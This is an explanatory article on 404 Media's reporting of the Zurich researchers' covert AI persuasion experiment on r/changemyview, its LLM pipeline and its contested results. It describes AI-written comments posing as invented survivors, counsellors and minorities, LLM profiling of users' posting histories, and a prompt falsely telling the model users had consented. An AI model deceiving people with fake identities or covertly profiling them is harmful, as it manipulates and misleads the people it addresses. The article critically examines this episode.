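# 404 Media's coverage of the University of Zurich AI persuasion experiment on Reddit

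## What did 404 Media report, and how did the story come out?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit. They wanted to test whether a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text, could change people's minds in a real discussion. Some comments were written as if by invented people, such as a rape survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators told users about the experiment on 26 April 2025. On 28 April, the technology news site 404 Media published an article about it that many other outlets later cited.

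### The news site and the forum

Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole, Joseph Cox and Emanuel Maiberg founded and own 404 Media. All four came from Motherboard, Vice's technology section. The site launched on 22 August 2023, the Tuesday given in Outpost's *Journalists doing it for themselves, pt 404* (2023). Vice had declared bankruptcy earlier that year. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *404 Media and the hopes of worker owned journalism*, the founders named the site after the error code a browser shows when it cannot find a page. In their launch statement, they promised to report on online communities from the inside. Before April 2025, 404 Media had already covered a market for AI-written posts that promote products on Reddit.

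The forum, CMV for short, dates from 2013 and had about 3.8 million members in the spring of 2025. A user, known as the original poster, states an opinion and invites others to argue against it. Direct replies must challenge at least part of the view, while replies further down the thread may agree with it. When a comment changes the original poster's view, even partly, the poster gives the commenter a delta (∆).

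*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short, unsigned draft of the results that the researchers labelled an extended abstract, illustrates this with a real thread. The original poster wanted higher pay for teachers of subjects that schools struggle to staff. A commenter answered that paying the physics teacher more than the English teacher would breed resentment and show pupils which subjects the system values. The original poster thanked the commenter for pointing out factors the poster had ignored, and awarded a delta.

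Users collect deltas, and the forum ranks its most persuasive members on a leaderboard. Koebler more or less called it a competitive space on *Meta's AI Chat Bots Are a Disaster*, a 404 Media podcast episode from the week the story broke. The forum's rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-written text, and the CMV Mod Team (2025) wrote in *META* that it would have turned the researchers down if they had asked.

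### From the researchers' message to the news

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them through Reddit's mail system for moderators. The researchers described the message as a disclosure step in a study that the university's review board had approved. They said they had used multiple accounts and had not revealed that an AI wrote the comments. They acknowledged breaking the forum's rules and apologised, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They also sent a link to the extended abstract and a list of their accounts.

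Before going public, the moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university and waited for an answer, so the forum's users learned of the experiment almost four weeks after the moderators did, if not later. The moderators posted a public notice early on Saturday, 26 April. In it they quoted the researchers' message, described their complaint and the university's reply, and named thirteen accounts that were still active so that users could read the comments in context. They also invited the researchers to answer questions in the thread under the account name u/LLMResearchTeam.

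That post made the story public. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison summarized the experiment on his blog in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) and dismissed the comments as "grade A slop". 404 Media published its first article on Monday, 28 April. Retraction Watch, a site that covers retractions and research misconduct, published a piece that day based on the moderators' notice and its own exchange with one of them. 404 Media's second article followed on 29 April.

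404 Media can therefore claim only to have been the first news outlet to report the experiment. A news story of 28 April, which survives as a repost in Creative Collaboration's *Anonymous researchers used AI bots to experiment on a Reddit debate subreddit* (2025), credits the site with having "first spotted" the experiment, though it also describes the moderators' pinned announcement. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* noted that other outlets had already covered the experiment, which is consistent with 404 Media being first. The evidence comes from credits of this kind rather than a comparison of publication times, but nothing in the other coverage contradicts it.

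Koebler wrote in the first article that the moderators had revealed the experiment over the weekend, and he corrected Cox on the podcast for saying that the researchers had announced it themselves. Some later outlets were less careful. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* refers to a draft paper "obtained by 404 Media", although anybody reading the forum that weekend could open it. Ho (2025), writing for *The Washington Post* two days after 404 Media, correctly reported that the moderators had alerted the forum's users over the weekend. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1043* (2025), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, dates the incident to 26 April and lists the moderators' post ahead of every news report.

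### The article of 28 April

Koebler based 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* largely on documents that were already public. The moderators' notice provided the outline of events and several of the invented identities. The passage on guessing an original poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history came from the extended abstract.

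Koebler also drew on the researchers' replies to users in the thread, where they defended the secrecy as necessary for a realistic test. They also disclosed that Reddit's spam filters had "shadowbanned" 21 of their 34 accounts, hiding the accounts' posts from other users. That left 13, the same number of active accounts as on the moderators' list. The article puts the total at 1,783 comments.

The original reporting began with the moderators, who told 404 Media that they knew the principal investigator's name because the first message had included it. They said they were honouring a later request for privacy, while appreciating "the irony of the situation". They objected to an experiment on people who had not agreed to take part, but said they were not against research in general and had helped more than a dozen academic teams whose work reached peer-reviewed journals.

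Koebler also went through the accounts' comments and quoted some that sound like a stranger confiding in the reader. The moderators had quoted a few lines from the supposed survivor of statutory rape; 404 Media quoted much more of that comment and named the account that posted it. The article also quoted the supposed Black critic of Black Lives Matter, whom the moderators had only mentioned, and a self-described domestic violence shelter worker, who was not among the moderators' examples.

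404 Media's most durable addition to the story was an archive of the comments. Hundreds of them vanished from Reddit overnight, and 404 Media published copies of as many as it had managed to save. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* directed readers to the archive. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* also credited 404 Media with preserving the texts, and said that those responsible for the comments had deleted them. 404 Media did not say who had removed them, and Reddit is at least as likely to have done it. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote on the Monday that the company had banned every account in the experiment and had worked with the moderators to remove the AI-written material. The moderators had meant to leave the comments up for a while. Without the archive, outsiders would have had to rely heavily on the excerpts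 in the moderators' notice.

The moderators had reported that the researchers claimed approval from a university review board, and that the university had investigated the moderators' complaint and formally warned the principal investigator. Koebler mentioned none of this in his 28 April article, and wrote only that the university had not responded to him. Retraction Watch put the university's approval and the warning in its second paragraph. A reader who saw only 404 Media's article that Monday could easily have thought the researchers were acting without any institution's backing.

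### The article of 29 April

A day later, 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* added the university's response. A spokesperson described the advice that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had given the researchers, announced an investigation, and said that the researchers had decided not to publish. The information in the headline was already public. It came from a comment that Lee had posted on Reddit on Monday evening, and Reddit referred 404 Media to that comment when the site asked for a response.

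Until then, the public knew the university's position only through the moderators, who had quoted a letter defending publication. 404 Media's article carried the first detailed statement from the university itself, possibly by only a few hours. Engadget added the same statement, which it had received by email, at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time on Tuesday. Futurism's *Reddit Drama Escalates* and Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* both credited 404 Media for the news about publication.

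The article also reproduced the researchers' instructions to the LLM that profiled original posters, including a false assurance that the users had consented. The researchers had already published these instructions in their study materials. But few readers of a forum thread follow links to such materials, so the article brought the instructions to a much larger audience.

### What 404 Media could not find out

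Koebler could not learn the researchers' names. Neither the extended abstract nor the study preregistration it linked to named them. The researchers had set up an email address for questions about the experiment, but when Koebler wrote to it, they declined to answer his questions or identify themselves "given the current circumstances". On the second day they referred him to the university, which cited privacy and would not even name their department.

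For a day or so, it was uncertain whether the researchers were from the University of Zurich. The first article began, "A team of researchers who say they are from the University of Zurich". Cox recalled on the podcast that he added the qualification because the group was so opaque about who it was. The university and Reddit later confirmed the link, and the second article dropped the qualification. Swissinfo later reported that there was still confusion about who was responsible for the study.

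On the podcast, Koebler also said the AI might have picked an identity to suit the person it was answering. For example, it might have posed as a Black man because the person's profile suggested that a Black man would persuade them best. He made clear that this was a guess, saying "We don't know".

### "Secretly", "massive", "unauthorized"

"Secretly" has the firmest support of the three charged words in the first headline. The researchers told the moderators that they had not disclosed the use of AI because disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and neither the moderators nor Reddit knew about the study while it ran. Koebler overstated the secrecy only on the podcast, where he said that nobody besides the team had known. The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand, as he mentioned later in the same conversation.

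"Unauthorized" comes from the title of the moderators' notice. Koebler put the word in quotation marks in his opening sentence, but the headline has it without them. Neither the forum nor Reddit had authorized the experiment, but the word is too blunt for the university, because *Can AI Change Your View?* says the ethics committee had approved the study. The CMV Mod Team disputed the scope of that approval, arguing that the researchers had later switched to personalized arguments without consulting the committee again.

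The word "massive" in the headline is a stretch. The researchers posted 1,783 comments over four months, or about fifteen a day, in a forum with millions of members. They made this argument themselves in replies to users, calling the number "very modest" and "negligible". But they also described the study as a "Large-Scale Online Field Experiment" in the title of their extended abstract, which weakens their argument. Koebler used "large-scale" in the article's first sentence, and it would have worked in the headline too.

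The researchers also objected to the word "bots", saying that a person had reviewed and posted every comment. 404 Media reported the objection and kept using the term. That usage is hard to fault, since the researchers themselves described their accounts as "semi-automated" and "AI-powered".

### Little on the results, and little afterwards

The articles include very little about whether the AI comments worked. That is reasonable for a story about deception, but it makes them a poor source on how persuasive the AI was. Koebler covered the results in a few sentences of the first article. By the researchers' count, the comments had earned 137 deltas and more than 20,000 upvotes, and the researchers claimed in their draft that the comments were more persuasive than a human baseline. Koebler pointed out that the draft had not been peer reviewed. He did not say what share of comments received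 a delta, how large the sample was, or how the researchers had measured human performance. The second article contains no results.

404 Media discussed the experiment again on that week's podcast, where Koebler was less troubled by the Zurich team than by the thought of companies or governments doing the same thing without ever telling anyone. As of November 2026, 404 Media's list of Reddit stories includes no further article about the experiment. Its later pieces on AI cover related problems, such as peptide sellers flooding a Reddit forum with posts to influence what ChatGPT and Google's AI search recommend. None of the listed stories reports how the university's investigation ended or what became of Reddit's legal demands.

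## How did the experiment find, write and post its comments?

404 Media published the profiling instructions and a handful of finished comments, but little about the steps between them. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' paper, describes a six-step pipeline in which LLMs did nearly all the work. They screened the posts, guessed at personal details of some posters, drafted replies and chose among the drafts.

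The researchers used a live forum because they distrusted the method of many earlier AI persuasion studies, which had recruited paid participants. Such participants know they are being observed and may behave differently as a result. People on CMV were arguing about views they had chosen to post, and did not know they were in a study.

### From a new post to a published reply

The researchers illustrated the pipeline with the post about teachers' pay. Anthropic's LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had access to web search, first checked whether someone could answer the post using only knowledge from before 2024. The check was necessary because at least one of the models had no information about events after December 2023, and a reply that missed a recent election would probably have looked odd. The arguments about physics teachers' salaries don't depend on recent news, so this post could pass the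 check.

Software then assigned the post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the LLMs saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalized:** the LLMs also received a guess at five traits of the original poster.
- **Community-aligned:** the reply came from a model that the researchers had trained further on old CMV comments that had won deltas, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms.

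The researchers grouped posts by topic and readability, then randomly assigned the posts within each group to conditions. Otherwise, one condition might by chance have received most of the posts on religion, for example, and looked worse as a result. The researchers did not report which condition the teachers' pay post was assigned to.

The next step, profiling, applied only to the personalized condition. The LLMs then wrote sixteen candidate replies to each post. In the generic and personalized conditions, the drafts came from a mix of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In the community-aligned condition, they all came from the specially trained version of GPT-4o. This is a small flaw in the design, because the community-aligned and generic replies differed in both the training and the mix of models, so any gap between them can't be attributed to the forum's style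 alone.

An LLM judge then compared drafts in pairs in a single-elimination tournament, which takes four rounds with sixteen drafts. The researchers did not name the judge or give its criteria in the abstract. The winning reply to the teachers' pay post opened by claiming that the proposal would make the shortage "worse, not better".

Finally, one of the researchers' accounts posted the winning comment after a random delay. The delays followed a bell curve centred on 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10 minutes and a maximum of three hours. The average wait was somewhat longer than 15 minutes because the minimum cuts off much more of the curve than the maximum.

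### Guessing who the original poster was

In the personalized condition, an LLM read the original poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation. The prompt that 404 Media printed described the model as an "expert investigator" in online profiling. The model could choose from six age bands, from 18–24 to 65 and over, and three political orientations: progressive, conservative or centrist. It could enter any city or country as the location, and it could answer "unknown" for any trait.

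The researchers also listed clues for the model to look for, such as mentions of a first job or of retirement, regional slang, local sports teams and the political forums a person visited. They falsely told the model that users had consented, and instructed it not to worry about ethics or privacy.

If the teachers' pay post had been assigned to this condition, the profiling model might have described the poster as a progressive woman aged 25 to 34 living in Chicago. The drafting models would then have received that description along with the post, and could have tailored the argument to it.

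The researchers reportedly defended this step by saying that they had used only broad demographic traits, in a two-stage process that protected privacy. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* objected that the preregistration, the study plan they had filed, included instructions to use personal information to make the arguments more persuasive. The abstract does support the claim about two stages, because it says the drafting models received the traits and not the posting history. But a city is not a very broad trait, and the second stage didn't protect people's privacy in the first, when an LLM went through a hundred things they had written for other purposes.

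### The human check and the invented identities

The researchers wrote that a team member had reviewed every comment to make sure that nothing "harmful or unethical" was posted. The only statement of theirs that Retraction Watch quotes is a similar assurance they had sent to the moderators, which gives no detail about the review.

The team's plan was looser than the assurance. Kevin Munger, who has run online field experiments for nearly a decade, quotes the plan in his blog post *do not worry about ethical implications*. The team would review each comment "before or shortly after" it appeared, so a harmful comment could go up first and come down later. If a comment was ethically problematic, or mentioned that an AI had written it, a researcher would delete it and drop the post from the study. The check also helped keep the experiment hidden, which Munger suspects was its main purpose.

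The comments that stayed up used many invented identities. One account posed as a male survivor of statutory rape who was "not especially traumatized" and used his story to argue that women suffer sexual violence more often and more severely. Another posed as a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse. The Decoder also lists accounts posing as doctors, lawyers, veterans and a surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

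Some comments also made extreme arguments, including one that, according to The Decoder, proposed killing people born with severe disabilities. People do argue for shocking positions on a debate forum, and readers can at least answer those arguments, but they have no way to check what a stranger says about their childhood.

The instructions for writing replies may explain how these comments got past a reviewer who was looking for unethical content. Willison reprinted part of the planned prompt, which Raphael Wimmer had found in a document connected with the study. It prohibited deception about "facts and real events" but allowed the LLM to "make up a persona" and share details of past experiences. An LLM following this prompt could not invent a statistic about immigration, but it could invent a Hispanic wife whose parents came from El Salvador, as one comment did, and then report how her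 relatives voted and what they thought of border control.

So the invented identities were probably not a malfunction that the reviewers missed. If the reviewers followed the same rule as the prompt, they had no reason to stop comments that used invented identities. But the wording comes from the plan, and the researchers may have changed it before or during the experiment.

The Decoder guessed that the false identities were part of the personalized condition, but the passage Willison quotes doesn't limit them to it. An LLM could pose as a veteran in a thread about the army without knowing a reader's age or politics.

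### What the archived comments contained

The examples in the press were the ones that shocked people, so they may not be typical. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), researchers at universities in Singapore, examined a much larger set of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, which the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The median comment was 226 words long. The researchers used an LLM to label each comment for references to identity, claims to authority, and agreement or disagreement with the other person.

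| What the comment contained | Share of the 1,532 comments |
|---|---|
| Any identity content | 67.2% |
| A first-person identity claim | 42.9% |
| An appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Stated credentials | 3.9% |
| An outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Some disagreement | 93.3% |
| Some agreement or concession | 72.6% |

The second row, which matters most here, amounts to 657 comments in which the supposed writer claimed to be a certain kind of person. An LLM wrote them, so the claims were false, and invented identities were a routine part of the experiment. These identities seldom included a formal qualification and more often rested on modest claims that are almost impossible to disprove. In one comment, for example, the supposed author claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts.

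The 67.2% figure calls for more caution. It combines first-person claims with what Jaidka and Ahmed call identity targeting, which they define as references to the other person's characteristics. But their examples include passing mentions of teenagers, American tourists and "Abrahamic faiths". By that standard, it would be hard to discuss politics or religion without targeting someone's identity.

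The high rate of disagreement isn't surprising either, because CMV requires every direct reply to challenge the original poster's view. Together, the last two rows of the table imply that at least 65.9% of the comments both agreed and disagreed with the poster, so the usual approach was to concede something and then disagree.

Jaidka and Ahmed also looked for faulty reasoning and found that 43.8% of the comments used a vivid case as evidence of how common something is. In their conclusion, they describe confirmation bias, the habit of dismissing contrary evidence, as "especially prevalent", but they found it in 24.4% of the comments, which made it the fifth most common of the eight biases they looked for.

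Llama 3.3 70B, which is related to one of the models that wrote the comments, produced all of the labels. Two people checked 400 of its labels for faulty reasoning and agreed with about 95%, but Jaidka and Ahmed had used the same examples to improve their instructions, and they call the result an upper bound. They checked the identity labels less thoroughly, reviewing 100 cases and finding no systematic errors. For the authority and disagreement labels, they relied on an earlier study that had tested the same scheme.

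More fundamentally, the archive doesn't show which condition or model produced each comment. It can't be used to determine whether the personalized replies contained more invented identities than the generic ones, or whether the LLMs chose identities to suit the reader, as Koebler had speculated on 404 Media's podcast.

Jaidka and Ahmed compared the AI comments with earlier studies of CMV, not with human comments in the same threads. Those studies found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, and those that did usually drew on personal experience. The AI comments look very different, but the topics may have differed too. Jaidka and Ahmed call a comparison within the same threads a priority for future work.

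They also go beyond the evidence when they write that at least some of the agents had orders to disregard ethics "in their persuasive exchanges", and when they treat the archive as a record of LLMs persuading people under minimal constraints. The line about not worrying over ethics comes from the profiling prompt. Munger also identifies it as an instruction to the profiler, whose output went to the model that wrote the replies. The part of the writing prompt that Willison quotes did set a weak limit by forbidding lies about facts.

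Alpert and Adams (2025) blur the same distinction in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* by tying the false claim about consent to all three main models without mentioning profiling. The researchers may have used similar wording elsewhere, but none of these authors quotes an example.

The archive's 1,532 comments come from 1,515 threads, so the accounts almost never posted twice in the same discussion. The experiment therefore tested single written arguments and has little bearing on what an LLM could do in a long conversation.

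### Why the counts differ

Press reports, including those of 404 Media and The Decoder, give a total of 1,783 comments, 251 more than Jaidka and Ahmed had. They do not explain the difference, but deletion is the most likely cause. Hundreds of comments disappeared from Reddit soon after the moderators' announcement, and the Zurich researchers' plan called for deleting any comment that failed their check. The archive may also include comments from outside the experiment. Jaidka and Ahmed count five Reddit forums in their data, although they describe all the comments as coming from CMV.

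The abstract gives an even lower figure of 1,061 posts, of which the researchers analysed only 478. They wrote it while the experiment was still running, so the accounts presumably went on commenting afterwards. The abstract reports a little over 10,000 points of comment karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, whereas the researchers later told CMV users that the comments had earned more than 20,000 upvotes. The two measures are not identical, but they are close enough to suggest that the experiment had grown in the meantime.

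The experiment used 34 accounts. In their notice, the moderators named only the 13 that were still active, and heise online mistook those for the total. Jaidka and Ahmed mention all 34 in their introduction but have only 33 in their data, perhaps because one account had no surviving comments.

They also report that the accounts earned between 6 and 12 deltas each. That can't be true of all 34 accounts, because together they would have earned at least 204 deltas, and the researchers claimed only 137. The range would fit the 13 accounts on the moderators' list.

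## What did the results show about AI persuasion?

*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the 478 AI comments it analysed won deltas three to six times as often as ordinary users' direct replies. It also ranks each AI condition against individual CMV users.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
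| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The 95% interval is the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. It is wide for the AI conditions because each had few comments. "Three to six times" comes from dividing the rounded rates, 9% and 18%, by 3%. The unrounded rates give ratios of 3.3 and 6.7.

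To calculate the percentiles, the researchers took every user who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and calculated the share of their comments that had won a delta. Experts were the users who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers counted only direct replies in the human baseline, but they did not say whether they did the same for individual users. If they counted follow-up replies too, a person who needed five messages to win one delta would score 20%. The ranking would then overstate how persuasive the AI accounts were relative to users, because the AI accounts almost never posted twice in a thread.

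The researchers wrote that the personalized comments were approaching thresholds that experts associate with "existential AI risks". A forum score is weak evidence for that claim, especially because the users being persuaded had asked strangers to argue with them.

### Personalization made no detectable difference

The researchers did not report how many of the 478 comments belonged to each condition. An even split of about 159 each is probably close, because recalculating the intervals with that number reproduces the published ones. On that assumption, the personalized comments won about 29 deltas, the generic ones about 27 and the community-aligned ones about 14.

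The personalized comments' advantage over the generic ones amounts to about two deltas. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 7 percentage points in favour of the generic comments to more than 9 in favour of the personalized ones. If the true gap were as small as the observed one, the researchers would have needed more than 15,000 comments in each condition to have a good chance of detecting it. The Decoder reported that personalized AI had the highest persuasive power, which is true of the sample but is almost no evidence that personalization helps. The personalized condition was the only one that required an LLM to go through people's posting histories.

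A much larger study suggests that any real gain from personalization would be small. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 LLMs argue with 76,977 British adults about political issues. Giving an LLM information about the person added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and no method of personalization added more than one point.

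One of those methods simply gave the LLM the participant's starting opinion and their explanation of it. By that standard, the generic comments on CMV were already personalized, because the LLMs had read a post stating someone's view and the reasons for it. The personalized condition added only the five guessed traits.

The gap between the generic and community-aligned comments is more likely to be real, but its interval, from about half a point to 15 points, barely excludes zero. The community-aligned model did worse at winning deltas despite being trained on comments that had won them. This is less surprising given that Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant gain from training models on 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations.

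### Were the AI comments really better than people's?

The researchers randomly assigned posts among the AI conditions, but not between AI and human comments. The headline comparison between AI and human comments may therefore partly reflect differences in the posts and the timing. People chose which posts to answer and when, while the AI accounts answered posts that had passed a filter, usually within the first half hour or so.

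The researchers wrote that their results held when they controlled for how soon a comment appeared after the post, and that the results were similar across topics and levels of readability, but they gave no figures for these checks. They also credited a human commenter's direct reply with a delta if the delta came at any point in the discussion that followed it, which favored the human side of the comparison.

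A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts their accounts had answered, or 55%, because the posts were later deleted. If posters tended to delete threads in which nobody had convinced them, dropping those threads removed failures and raised the AI's success rate. But some posters may have deleted threads because they were embarrassed at losing an argument, which would have lowered the rate. The researchers did not report how many posts were deleted in each condition, or whether they removed human replies to deleted posts from the baseline.

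The analysed comments won about 70 deltas. If all 583 dropped comments had failed, the overall rate would fall from 14.6% to 6.6%, a rough lower bound that is still about 2.4 times the human baseline. The final totals reported by The Decoder and other outlets, 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, give a rate of 7.7%, or 2.8 times the baseline. Neither figure is a better estimate than the published one, because the totals probably include comments that Reddit had hidden from everyone. But they show how much the "six times" figure depends on which posts the researchers kept.

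Effort also matters. The human baseline includes every direct reply, and some of those will be only a line or two long, while the median AI comment ran to 226 words. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared 3,016 older CMV replies that had won a delta with 3,016 replies to the same posts that had not. Of the nine text features it examined, reply length was the strongest predictor of success. A fairer test would have compared the AI comments with human replies of similar length, or with replies from people paid to write one careful reply each.

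An LLM had also picked each AI comment from sixteen drafts in a tournament. This may have given the comments only a modest advantage, because LLMs may be poor judges of what persuades people. When Chen and colleagues asked eight LLMs whether a reply would change the original poster's view, the LLMs' answers matched the actual posters' only slightly more often than chance. That test is an imperfect guide because it didn't have the LLMs compare two drafts, as the Zurich tournament did. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick the most persuasive of at least twelve candidate messages. It added 2.3 points for the open models they had trained for conversation themselves, and only about 0.6 for models that companies had already refined.

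Invented identities may also account for part of the effect, but the experiment can't show how much because no condition excluded them. Chen and colleagues found that appeals to credibility, which include appeals to personal experience, rarely succeeded alone but were associated with more deltas when combined with other kinds of argument, as they were in most of the AI comments.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) found that appeals to authority were associated with slightly less persuasion, both in chats between people and GPT-5 and in an older set of 750 debates. Neither study randomly assigned the appeals, so neither establishes how much falsely claiming to be a veteran or a counsellor affected persuasion on CMV.

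The CMV Mod Team raised a different objection, that using several LLMs makes the findings unsound. They are right if the question is which model was persuasive, but this doesn't affect the comparison between personalized and generic comments, because the same mix of models wrote both.

### A delta is a concession, and concessions fade

CMV users award deltas publicly, for even partial changes of view, on a forum whose members admire people who concede. The original poster in the thread about teachers' pay, for example, awarded a delta but may still have wanted to pay physics teachers more. Some users will award a delta out of courtesy, and others will change their minds later without returning to award one.

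The researchers reported no follow-up with the posters. Studies with follow-ups suggest that much of the effect would have faded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Opinions can also partly revert within a single conversation. When Moore and colleagues asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5, about half barely changed their views, while the rest shifted early and then moved partway back.

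The best-known evidence for lasting change comes from a 2024 article in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, which reported that talking to a chatbot cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The Zurich researchers cited it as evidence that LLMs can cause lasting changes in opinion. *Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that Costello and his coauthors had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset.

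The authors sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that the results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The journal was still evaluating it when the notice appeared. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own. The finding will probably hold up, but the exact numbers won't be settled until the journal decides.

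Some of the original posters may have been bots. AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums, and a delta from a bot doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Bot deltas would affect the human baseline too, so they would inflate the AI's advantage only if bots were especially likely to award deltas to AI-written replies. The researchers did not report trying to screen for bots.

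### Did anybody notice the AI?

The researchers wrote that CMV users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But Reddit said in the statement that Engadget quoted that it had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts".

Both claims can be true, because the researchers were describing users and Reddit was describing its own systems. By the researchers' count, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of their 34 accounts (62%), and Ho reported that this happened within the first two weeks, so the accounts as a group did not blend in seamlessly. Reddit may not have recognised the writing as AI, since a filter can catch a new account by how it behaves. The other 13 accounts kept posting for months.

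The users' silence is weak evidence too. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure people that discussing the fake accounts in that thread would not break the forum's Rule 3. Users who suspected a commenter of being a bot therefore had a reason not to say so publicly. The accounts were also easy to miss because they posted only 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 comments a day. The experiment tested whether a few AI comments could appear without anyone pointing them out, but a botnet large enough to shift opinion on a forum would leave many more traces.

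### What researchers have found with consent

The moderators argued that the experiment "demonstrates nothing new" and pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on CMV posts without posting anything to the forum. OpenAI (2025) described the test in the system card, or safety report, for its o3-mini model. The company collected existing posts and human replies that had proved persuasive, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then gave 3,000 ratings of the replies' persuasiveness, on a scale from 1 to 5.

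GPT-4o, which also wrote drafts for the Zurich experiment, scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles, as did o1 and o3-mini. In this test, a score at the 80th percentile means a randomly chosen AI reply has an 80% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI concluded that its models were not clearly superhuman.

OpenAI's lower figure isn't directly comparable to the Zurich team's 99th percentile, because the two measure different things. OpenAI compared single replies, and its human replies had already persuaded somebody. The Zurich researchers compared an average with the records of individual users, most of whose comments had persuaded nobody. One weakness of OpenAI's method is that its evaluators judged arguments against someone else's opinion, and the person who holds that opinion may be harder to persuade.

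OpenAI has since given persuasion less prominence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated eleven days before the moderators' announcement, lists three tracked categories of danger, down from four, and critics noticed that persuasion was missing. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, who thought the company might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

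In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for an online quiz. Some took the quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another of the models in the Zurich experiment, or a person who earned money for succeeding.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude was pushing 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. The gap was about 3 percentage points when the pushed answer was right and 10 when it was wrong. Claude's influence declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' did not. The CMV experiment could not have detected a similar decline because an original poster normally encountered an AI account only once.

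An advantage of 7.6 points is real, but it's far smaller than a sixfold one. This is partly because deltas are rare, so a modest absolute gain becomes a large multiple, whereas many quiz takers would have picked the persuader's answer anyway. Some of the remaining difference is probably due to the human persuaders, who were trying to persuade in the quiz study but included anyone with a Reddit account in the Reddit study.

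Among the studies whose participants gave consent, the closest match to a CMV comment is a side test by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which some participants read a single 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of chatting with it. Their figures imply that the message moved opinion by about 7 points on the 100-point scale. Conversations moved opinion 41% more than the message did, so the Zurich experiment tested LLMs in one of their weaker formats.

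Across their experiments, the most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain request to be persuasive, and also beat storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. But the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The Zurich models date from 2024, and later models have been tested against stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in text chats about British policy. All participants had consented to take part but were not told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

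| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved opinion nearly three times as far as random members of the public did, and about one and a half times as far as the debaters, four of whom were world champions. Because its advantage was smaller over more skilled people, there is good reason to distrust any single figure for how much more persuasive AI is than "humans".

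The same team found that most of the AI's advantage came from writing longer messages and replying faster. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

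In principle, a forum removes much of this advantage, because anyone on CMV can spend an hour on a reply and fill it with evidence. But few people will do that for a stranger, while an LLM can write such a reply to every new post. The Zurich comments may have succeeded more because of this ability than because of any special skill in argument.

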